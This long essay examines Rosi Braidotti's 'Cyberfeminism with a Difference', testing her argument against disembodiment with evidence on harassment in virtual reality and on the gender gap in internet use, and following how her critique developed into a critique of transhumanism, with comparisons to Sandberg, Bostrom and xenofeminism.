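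Braidotti argues that women should remake what the body means instead of running away from it. By "deconstructing the body" she means taking apart the social codes that mark someone with a female body as a lesser kind of person. On her account, women are confined by these codes and not by flesh itself, and the codes stay in force even when one woman evades them. The others in the discussion probably assume that jk47 is a man, so they listen to her because they have mistaken her for the neutral person. Once she mentions her pregnancy, the codes apply to her again, as they always have to women who never hid their sex.

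This seems to me a good answer to anyone who proposes disembodiment as a politics for women in general, but it is much weaker against disembodiment as an occasional relief. A woman can sometimes use a neutral name and still campaign against the codes. Braidotti recommends treating femininity as a costume, and it isn't clear why taking the costume off for a few hours should be worse than exaggerating it. She also says the riot girls want "our own transcendental dimension", so she can't object to every wish to get beyond oneself. Her answer covers only the part of embodiment that consists of codes. Someone in chronic pain may want to be rid of the body for reasons that would remain even if its meaning changed.

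The answer also depends on the factual claim that the codes follow women into virtual worlds, for which there is a fair amount of evidence. Some of it predates the essay. In 1993 the journalist Julian Dibbell described how a user of LambdaMOO, a world made entirely of text, had used a program to make other people's characters appear to perform sexual acts against their will. Braidotti worried about designers who would build such scenes into their products, but this user created them without the designers' help and without images.

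Headsets have made the problem more physical. For *Harassment in Social Virtual Reality* (2019), Lindsay Blackwell and colleagues interviewed 25 users of social virtual reality, where people meet as avatars. They found that live voices, the feeling of being present in an avatar's body, and simulated grabbing could all make harassment worse. When Jessica Outlaw and Beth Duckles surveyed more than 600 regular users in 2018, about half of the women and over a third of the men reported sexual harassment. The respondents were volunteers, so the survey can't give reliable rates for all users, and too many men reported harassment to explain the problem simply as men harassing women. But the findings are strong evidence against the idea that people leave gender behind when they use an avatar.

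Braidotti discusses virtual reality as a form of disembodiment, which is difficult to reconcile with how people use it. A headset tracks its wearer's head and hands and transmits her voice, and she feels it when a stranger's avatar reaches for her. Virtual reality has turned out to be one of the more bodily ways of being online. Braidotti's argument applies better to the dream of living as pure mind, which the designers of these headsets never came close to achieving.

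### Are there only two positions?

Braidotti complains that cyberpunk's cosmic mother is "quite essentialistic", meaning that the image gives women a fixed nature. Critics can make the same complaint about her, because she says that men in general want to return to the womb and women in general want to get out of it. Her whole argument against disembodiment also assigns different positions to men and women.

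Braidotti replies that sexual difference concerns positions in a society, so an account of it needn't describe what women are really like. In *Affirming the Affirmative*, she extends the reply to race by speaking of "genderisation" and "racialisation", which happen to people, and says that advanced capitalism promotes "feminism without women, racism without races". Racism doesn't stop when people stop believing in races, and showing that "man" and "woman" are not natural kinds would likewise leave the asymmetry between them unchanged.

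I think this answers the charge about biology, but the charge about race is harder to answer. Braidotti says that the burden of being different also falls on people who are not white, own no property or don't speak the dominant language, and near the end of the essay she calls for rethinking gender, class and race together. In the *Editorial* to the issue, Berland and Kember credit her with showing how racism and sexism shape technoscience's attention to the body. Yet she calls the asymmetry between the sexes "basic" without explaining why it should come before the others. Her list of excluded people would include a Black man whom the police see as a threatening body, but her account of what men have lost and how they could get it back leaves him out.

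Transgender people have no place in either. The date doesn't fully explain this, since Paasonen recalls that the Toronto artist Nancy Paterson, who had written an essay called "Cyberfeminism" in 1992, was already defining the term by "cultural diversity, trans-gender politics" and the ubiquity of technology. A transgender woman who wants to change her body wants one she can live in, not an escape from embodiment, and a virtual body has helped some people. Guo Freeman and colleagues, in *(Re)discovering the Physical Body Online* (2022), studied transgender, genderfluid and non-binary users of social virtual reality, who used avatars to explore and express their gender. Braidotti dismisses the "phantasy of multiple re-embodiments" in her introduction, and she has no way of distinguishing this use of avatars from identity tourism.

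One could repair the argument by basing it on the asymmetry between people who pass for neutral and people whom others mark as different, with sex as an important case. The objection to disembodiment would still hold, since the bodiless person would still be modelled on whoever passed for neutral before. But sexual difference would no longer be the foundation, and Braidotti would probably reject the repair for that reason.

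### Did the gender gap widen?

Braidotti also predicted that the technology would intensify the gender gap "in the short range". By this she meant three things, which have since changed in different ways: women's use of computers and the internet, their share in programming and design, and the distance between rich and poor countries.

Most early internet users were men. A late-1990s article in Global Policy Forum's archive gives Brazil as an example, where men were about 75 per cent of users. InternetNews' *Home Access on the Rise in the Middle East* reports that women's share in an early online survey of Arab users had risen from 4.2 to 6 per cent. If Braidotti had been right about use, these gaps should have grown, at least for a time. No good worldwide series covers the years just after 1996, so they may have widened briefly. But American women had caught up by about 2000. In Brazil,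 37.5 per cent of women and 38.0 per cent of men used the internet in 2010, according to *Measuring the Information Society 2011* from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies. Women were slightly ahead in New Zealand, while the European Union still had a gap of more than five percentage points.

Progress has since been slower. ITU's *Data show a lack of progress in closing the gender gap* (2025) puts the worldwide ratio of women's to men's rates of use at 0.92, the same as in 2019. Europe, the Americas and the former Soviet region had reached parity, the Arab States stood at 0.86, and Africa had risen from 0.70 to 0.78. The latest figures, from ITU (2026), show use by 79 per cent of men and 74 per cent of women, a ratio of 0.94. ITU revises its older estimates every year, so one shouldn't make too much of the difference between two releases.

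Braidotti was wrong about internet use, judging by the ratio of women's use to men's. The difference in numbers makes her look more prescient, since about 280 million more men than women were online in 2025, several times the entire online population of 1996. But the ratio is the better test of what she feared, because the internet grew so much in between that the difference could rise even while women were catching up.

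She was also wrong to expect the gap between rich and poor countries to grow, although it is still very large. In the late 1990s South Asia had 23 per cent of the world's people and less than one per cent of its internet users. By 2025, 51 per cent of South Asian women used mobile internet, according to *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2026* (2026) from GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. They were 25 per cent less likely than men to use it, down from 66 per cent in 2017. In Sub-Saharan Africa this gender gap shrank from 36 to 26 per cent, but the number of women without mobile internet rose from 211 to 226 million because the population grew faster than access. Developing Telecoms (2026) reports that gender gaps tend to be two to three times wider in the countryside than in cities. In high-income countries 93 per cent of people are online, compared with 32 per cent in low-income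 ones.

Her forecast was most accurate about programming and design. In the United States, women held 35 per cent of computing jobs in 1990 and 26 per cent in 2013, according to the American Association of University Women's *Solving the Equation* (2015), and the share has stayed near the lower figure since. These figures cover only one country and don't show whether the new technology contributed to the decline. But women started using the internet much faster than they started building it, which is roughly what one would expect if the credibility gap was real. Hiring more women might not close that gap, since according to Braidotti women have absorbed the old images too.

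## How did the essay's argument become a critique of transhumanism?

Transhumanism is a movement that seeks to enhance human beings through technology and, in some versions, to free minds from biological bodies. In 1990 the philosopher Max More defined it as a class of philosophies that aim to continue and accelerate the evolution of intelligent life beyond its present human form. *Cyberfeminism with a Difference* does not contain the word. Braidotti was thinking about films, games and celebrities, though she could have come across the term, because in 1994 *Wired* magazine had profiled More's circle, a Californian group called the Extropians who hoped to defeat death.

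Braidotti came closest to addressing transhumanism in her remarks on Jeff Koons's ceramic Michael Jackson. She writes that some people see the deliberate pursuit of perfection "as a complement to evolution" that raises the embodied self to a higher stage. The transhumanist Max More could have endorsed this description almost unchanged. Braidotti calls it "the posthuman world view", though she later used "posthuman" for her own, opposing philosophy.

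Braidotti gradually adopted the word "posthuman" for her own position. In *Affirming the Affirmative*, written shortly before her book *Transpositions* (2006), she asks whether the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, by then a major influence on her, offers a posthuman theory. She answers no if the word means a "neo-liberal celebration of the fake", and yes if it means a wider sense of what living beings can become. By *The Posthuman* (2013), she defends the second meaning and uses "trans-humanist" for much of what she had disliked in the first. In her Tanner Lectures, she defines the posthuman subject as a "materially embedded, multilayered, nomadic entity", which is nearly the opposite of a mind stored on a disk.

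Transhumanists use "posthuman" for a future being whose abilities far exceed those of anyone alive now. In *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, Herbrechter (2026), who counts Braidotti among the field's founders, tries to keep the terms clear by reserving "posthuman" for the figure and "posthumanism" for the discourse about it. This helps, but a newcomer who hears Braidotti welcome the posthuman may still think she supports transhumanism, which she attacks.

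### Who counts as a cyborg?

The first big change after 1996 was in whose bodies Braidotti wrote about. In *Between the No Longer and the Not Yet* (2002), an article for the Slovenian journal *Filozofski vestnik*, she says that cyborgs are no longer fictional. Her examples include fighter pilots, whose reactions merge with those of their computers, and underpaid women and children in offshore factories. The factory worker doesn't look like a cyborg as the pilot does, but her body is just as tied to the machinery, and the pilot would have no computer without people like her. This partly answers Faith Wilding's complaint that cyberfeminists had little to offer the women who assembled the chips.

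Braidotti's evidence is sometimes poor. She writes that hardly 20 per cent of the world's households had electricity, but International Energy Agency figures from the time implied that about three quarters of the world's people had it. Her general point about unequal access still holds, though the gap was much smaller than she thought.

*Die materielle Grundlage virtueller Subjektivität* (2005), the German version of a 2003 article, opens with the claim that virtual reality, strictly speaking, does not exist, and that what does exist is a physical infrastructure. This infrastructure is concentrated in big cities, where advanced information centres stand near the homes of badly paid migrants. Braidotti then discusses what she calls available bodies, whose egg cells, wombs or transplant organs are used by others. Deleuze and his co-author Félix Guattari had written hopefully of a "body without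 organs", one released from its fixed, efficient organisation. Braidotti remarks that biotechnology has instead given us organs without bodies.

"Cyberfeminism with a Difference" treated the wish to leave the body mainly as a mistake about men and women. Here Braidotti also treats it as a mistake about where technology comes from, since the people who imagine themselves as pure information depend on the bodies of people who can't imagine themselves that way. This strengthens her argument, because readers can accept the new point without accepting a theory of sexual difference.

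### Old phrases, new opponents

Braidotti kept much of her wording. In 1996 she asked readers to give up both "the phantasy of multiple re-embodiments" and "the fatal attraction of nostalgia". In *The Posthuman* she calls for resistance to "the fatal attraction of nostalgia" and to "the fantasy of trans-humanist and other techno-utopias". In between, the 2002 article described a "double-pull" between hype and nostalgia, a passage she repeats almost word for word in *Affirming the Affirmative*.

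The nostalgic position hardly changes between 1996 and 2013, but the enthusiastic one does. The enthusiasts Braidotti criticized in 1996 wanted many bodies, to put on and take off, whereas the transhumanists of 2013 want to escape "the finite materiality of the enfleshed self", which sounds more like having no body at all. She had also attacked that wish near the end of the 1996 essay, as the old myth of "transcendence as flight from the body". In effect, she has combined two of her earlier targets under the name of transhumanism.

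Braidotti returns to the idea of flight in *Affirming the Affirmative*, where she describes a "flight from the human embodied self" into a machine's "fake transcendence". In *Cosmic Bells*, an undated essay for the Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank, which was online by April 2026, she criticises "the transhumanist delusion of flight from the body, the flesh and the earth", adding the earth to what is being fled. In *Posthuman Knowledge* (2025), based on a lecture she gave at Harvard in 2019, she describes the present as a time when a technological revolution coincides with a mass extinction, and people who plan to settle Mars can look as if they are using the technology to flee the extinction.

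The word "perfectibility" has a similar history. Koons applied it to Jackson. In 2002 Braidotti wrote that people had got their "prosthetic promises of perfectibility" and could now hand over their pound of flesh. *Cosmic Bells* contrasts transhumanism's promises of perfectibility with a return to reactionary forms of power. This contrast repeats the credibility gap described in the 1996 essay, with billionaires in place of video game makers.

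Braidotti recognised in transhumanism something she had been arguing against for years, so she did not develop a new reply to it. This makes her critique unusually consistent, but she also risks responding to the film *The Lawnmower Man* instead of what transhumanists have written.

Braidotti's criticism has grown more serious since 1996, when she was "sick and tired" of cyberspace as a toy for boys. In *Posthuman Feminism* (2022), the section "The Transhumanist Delusion" follows one on the mutations of capitalism, and the book's introduction links transhumanists to making money from living matter. *Cosmic Bells* names Elon Musk and borrows the word "technofeudalism" from the economist Yanis Varoufakis to describe the danger that technology billionaires pose to democracy. In a 2026 interview on the podcast Extrapolate with Rob Hof, Braidotti contrasts her posthumanism with the transhumanism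 of Musk and the investor Peter Thiel. According to the programme's summary, she thinks that technology oligarchs are trying to replace democracy with "hierarchical, enslaved societies".

A 2009 essay by Thiel offers some evidence for this. He wrote, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible", and rejected the ideology that everybody must die. But his opinions don't establish what transhumanists in general want, and many of them are neither rich nor hostile to democracy.

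### From sexual difference to living matter

Braidotti also changed the basis of her argument. In 1996 she rejected disembodiment because of the asymmetry between men and women, but in the 2002 article she relies on a distinction between two Greek words for life. *Bios* is the life of people who reason, speak and take part in society, and *zoe* is the life that humans share with animals. Western philosophers honoured *bios* and ranked *zoe* below it, along with the women and colonised peoples they placed closer to nature. Braidotti wants to reverse this ranking.

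She describes *zoe* as "an impersonal force that moves me without asking for my permission". Hearts beat and cells divide without any conscious decision. She suggests that consciousness may be only a secondary way of relating to the world, no grander than wolves howling at the moon. If so, someone who copied their conscious mind to a computer would preserve a part of themselves that had never been in control. She hinted at this in 1996 when she wrote that "the answer to metaphysics is metabolism".

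Sexual difference remains part of the argument. *Cosmic Bells* says that transhumanism promises to multiply the human and "his" capacities, and adds that the gender is no accident. In *The Posthuman* Braidotti maintains that bodily matter is always sexed, and warns that capitalism can blur the lines between genders and races while staying profoundly racist. But she now calls gender a historically contingent mechanism that captures what bodies can do, and thinks it a "conceptual error" to treat it as the permanent pattern of all power. She places people marked as different by sex, race or closeness to nature side by side. This comes surprisingly close to the repair the 1996 argument needed, which was to make the basic contrast one between people who pass for neutral and people who don't.

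The new position isn't entirely settled. In *Affirming the Affirmative* Braidotti mocked "a thousand little sexes", each with its own club, music and hairstyle, as a variation on consumerism. In 2022 she used the same phrase, adapted from Deleuze and Guattari, as the subtitle of a chapter praising sexuality beyond gender. She can say that she objects to consumerism and not to sexual variety, but the two will often be hard to distinguish.

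A more serious difficulty comes from her materialism. Braidotti holds that there is only one kind of matter, and in *The Posthuman* she follows Guattari in treating machines, like organisms, as able to organise themselves. On this view, a mind running on a computer would still be material, since it would need metal, electricity and somebody to repair it. Her philosophy implies that nobody can escape matter, which is a good reason to call disembodiment a delusion, but it doesn't explain what would be wrong with exchanging a body of flesh for one of another kind.

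She needs a further argument for that, and takes it from the literary critic Katherine Hayles, who wrote that the lethal thing is "the grafting of the posthuman onto a liberal humanist view of the self". On this view, the mistake is to picture a self that owns its body like a car and can trade it in while remaining the same independent person. *Cosmic Bells* develops this into the charge that transhumanists contradict themselves, because they say that computers can outdo the human brain but want to complete the European Enlightenment when they discuss values. This doesn't seem to be a contradiction, since a person can consistently believe that human brains are not the best possible thinkers and that freedom and reason are worth having. Why a superior machine should respect human values is a problem, but transhumanists have worried about it a good deal.

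Critics have doubted the whole framework. ArtReview's *Which Enlightenment Do You Prefer*, a hostile review of *Posthuman Feminism*, compares contemporary critical theory to a bad trip in which "everything is connected, but nothing means anything". The Spanish philosopher Luisa Posada Kubissa concludes that neither Braidotti's posthumanism nor her new feminism is convincing. Rodriguez-Muguruza (2022), in *Review of Rosi Braidotti's, Posthuman Feminism*, is much friendlier, but questions whether one project can combine ideas from so many feminist traditions without closer scrutiny. These doubts have some force against *zoe*, which includes viruses as well as forests. Life as such does not supply the principles of justice and responsibility that Braidotti needs to decide which to protect.

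### From irony to democratic control

In 1996 Braidotti's remedy was parody, along with rituals of mourning for the old idea of Woman. She already wanted cyberfeminists to cultivate "a culture of joy and affirmation", and in her work joy gradually replaced mourning. In the later *Affirming the Affirmative*, she called mourning and melancholia a dominant ideology of capitalist culture and disagreed with Judith Butler on the subject.

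Her alternative, affirmative ethics, comes from the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza, who thought that joy increases a being's power to act and sadness reduces it. It aims to turn painful experience into knowledge and then into action with other people. Patients whose illness nobody studies, for example, know from their frustration what research is missing, and can organise to get it done. In the podcast interview, Braidotti says that being against things isn't enough, and that affirmation is closer to stoicism than to the forced cheerfulness of the wellness industry.

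A political remedy suits Braidotti's new opponent better than parody, which can weaken the hold of an image but not a company's ownership of the brain implants it makes. In the 2005 article she had proposed an ethics of sustainability, based on a sense of limits and on collective responsibility for the technological environment people now live in. *Cosmic Bells* is more directly political. It argues that citizens should decide democratically how to regulate enhancement, and that different communities should try different ways of living with it. Braidotti mentions Indigenous nations that claim control of their own data, and laws that give rights to nature. Some people may choose not to be enhanced at all.

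Braidotti says less about what happens when a community and one of its members disagree. She promises to defend women, LGBTQ+ people and others whom "Man" has excluded, but a democratic majority could vote to restrict the hormones a transgender woman needs, a case for which transhumanists already have an answer.

### Do transhumanists despise the body?

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher and transhumanist, argued in 2001 for "morphological freedom", a right to change one's body as one wishes or to leave it unchanged. He argued that disabled people should therefore be free to refuse a cure if their condition has become part of who they are. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* (2013), More makes a similar reply to the charge of hating the flesh. He calls the body a "marvelous yet flawed piece of engineering" and says that transhumanists typically want to choose its form, not to deny it.

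Both replies are fair but limited. Someone who wants new hips or another thirty healthy years is hardly trying to escape the body, and Braidotti has no objection to prosthetics. But other transhumanist texts largely fit her description. In *Letter from Utopia* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom has a happy future being tell the reader, "Your body is a deathtrap." More spent years running Alcor, which freezes the dead in the hope of reviving them and lets customers preserve only the head. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology reports that transhumanists reduce the mind to information and expect conscious machines to make "fleshy humans obsolete". Braidotti's criticism therefore applies well to transhumanists who hope to upload minds but poorly to those who want better bodies.

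Their deeper disagreement is about choice. Sandberg starts from an individual who should be free to decide, whereas Braidotti thinks that individual's wishes are already shaped by money, race and sex, as Jackson's pursuit of perfection was. She is right that a free market in enhancements would put pressure on people who never wanted them. The right to refuse that Sandberg defends would protect them from legal compulsion, but not from an employer who prefers enhanced staff. It would, however, protect the transgender woman from her neighbours more reliably than a community vote would.

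*Cosmic Bells* is weakest when Braidotti describes who the transhumanists are. She names Musk as their most visible political spokesperson and Bostrom and James Lovelock as their "chief scientists". Bostrom is certainly a central figure, since he helped to found the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, but he is a philosopher. Lovelock was a scientist, and in *Novacene* (2019) he predicted that electronic beings would succeed humans as the leading form of intelligence. But he was far better known for developing, with the biologist Lynn Margulis, the Gaia hypothesis that living things help to keep the earth habitable, so he is an odd choice for a list of people who supposedly ignore the environment. Braidotti praises Margulis in the same essay and had cited the pair's work on Gaia with approval in 2022.

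Her claim that transhumanists consider neither the environmental nor the social consequences of technology is false as stated. Bostrom published a long paper on threats to human survival in 2002, and in 2003 he discussed whether genetic enhancement would widen inequality and whether governments should subsidise it for poor families. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), the sociologist James Hughes argued that enhancement should be democratically regulated and available to everyone, which is fairly close to what Braidotti recommends.

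A narrower criticism of transhumanism would be easier to defend. According to an article published by IEET, an institute that Bostrom and Hughes founded, Bostrom worries much less about carbon emissions than about a runaway "superintelligence". He discusses inequality mostly in terms of who gets to use a finished product, whereas Braidotti also asks who makes it and whose idea of improvement it serves. Some transhumanists noticed the omission before she did. In *On the Importance of Being a Cyborg Feminist*, Munkittrick (2009) faulted Bostrom's history of the movement for leaving out Donna Haraway, Butler and Michel Foucault, and urged fellow transhumanists to read Haraway.

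### A feminism that would change nature

Xenofeminism offers feminists an alternative to both Braidotti's position and the transhumanism of billionaires. It began with a manifesto that the collective Laboria Cuboniks published online in 2015, whose best-known line is "If nature is unjust, change nature!" The publisher's early description of *Posthuman Feminism* lists xenofeminists beside Pussy Riot among the activists continuing the feminist struggle. Like Braidotti, xenofeminists think that technology carries existing inequalities with it, and they don't trust the market to remove them.

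Xenofeminists are much more willing than Braidotti to treat biology as something to redesign. They also want to abolish gender, by which they mean a society where traits now called masculine or feminine no longer determine who has power. And they defend reason and universal aims, which Braidotti tends to associate with the "Man" of humanism. In *Xenofeminism* (2018), Helen Hester, a member of the collective, discusses the Del-Em, a simple home-made suction device that American feminists developed in the early 1970s so that women could extract their own menstrual blood and, where abortion was illegal, end early pregnancies. These women used technology to alter what their bodies did without wanting to become pure mind.

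Braidotti could welcome the Del-Em too, since a community made and shared it without a company in charge. She would disagree with xenofeminists over larger interventions, where changing nature means changing what other species depend on. Her concern for living matter lets her address those effects more easily than they can. But the xenofeminists have a clearer answer for a transgender woman deciding about hormones, because they can support her without first asking whether she is fleeing from her body.
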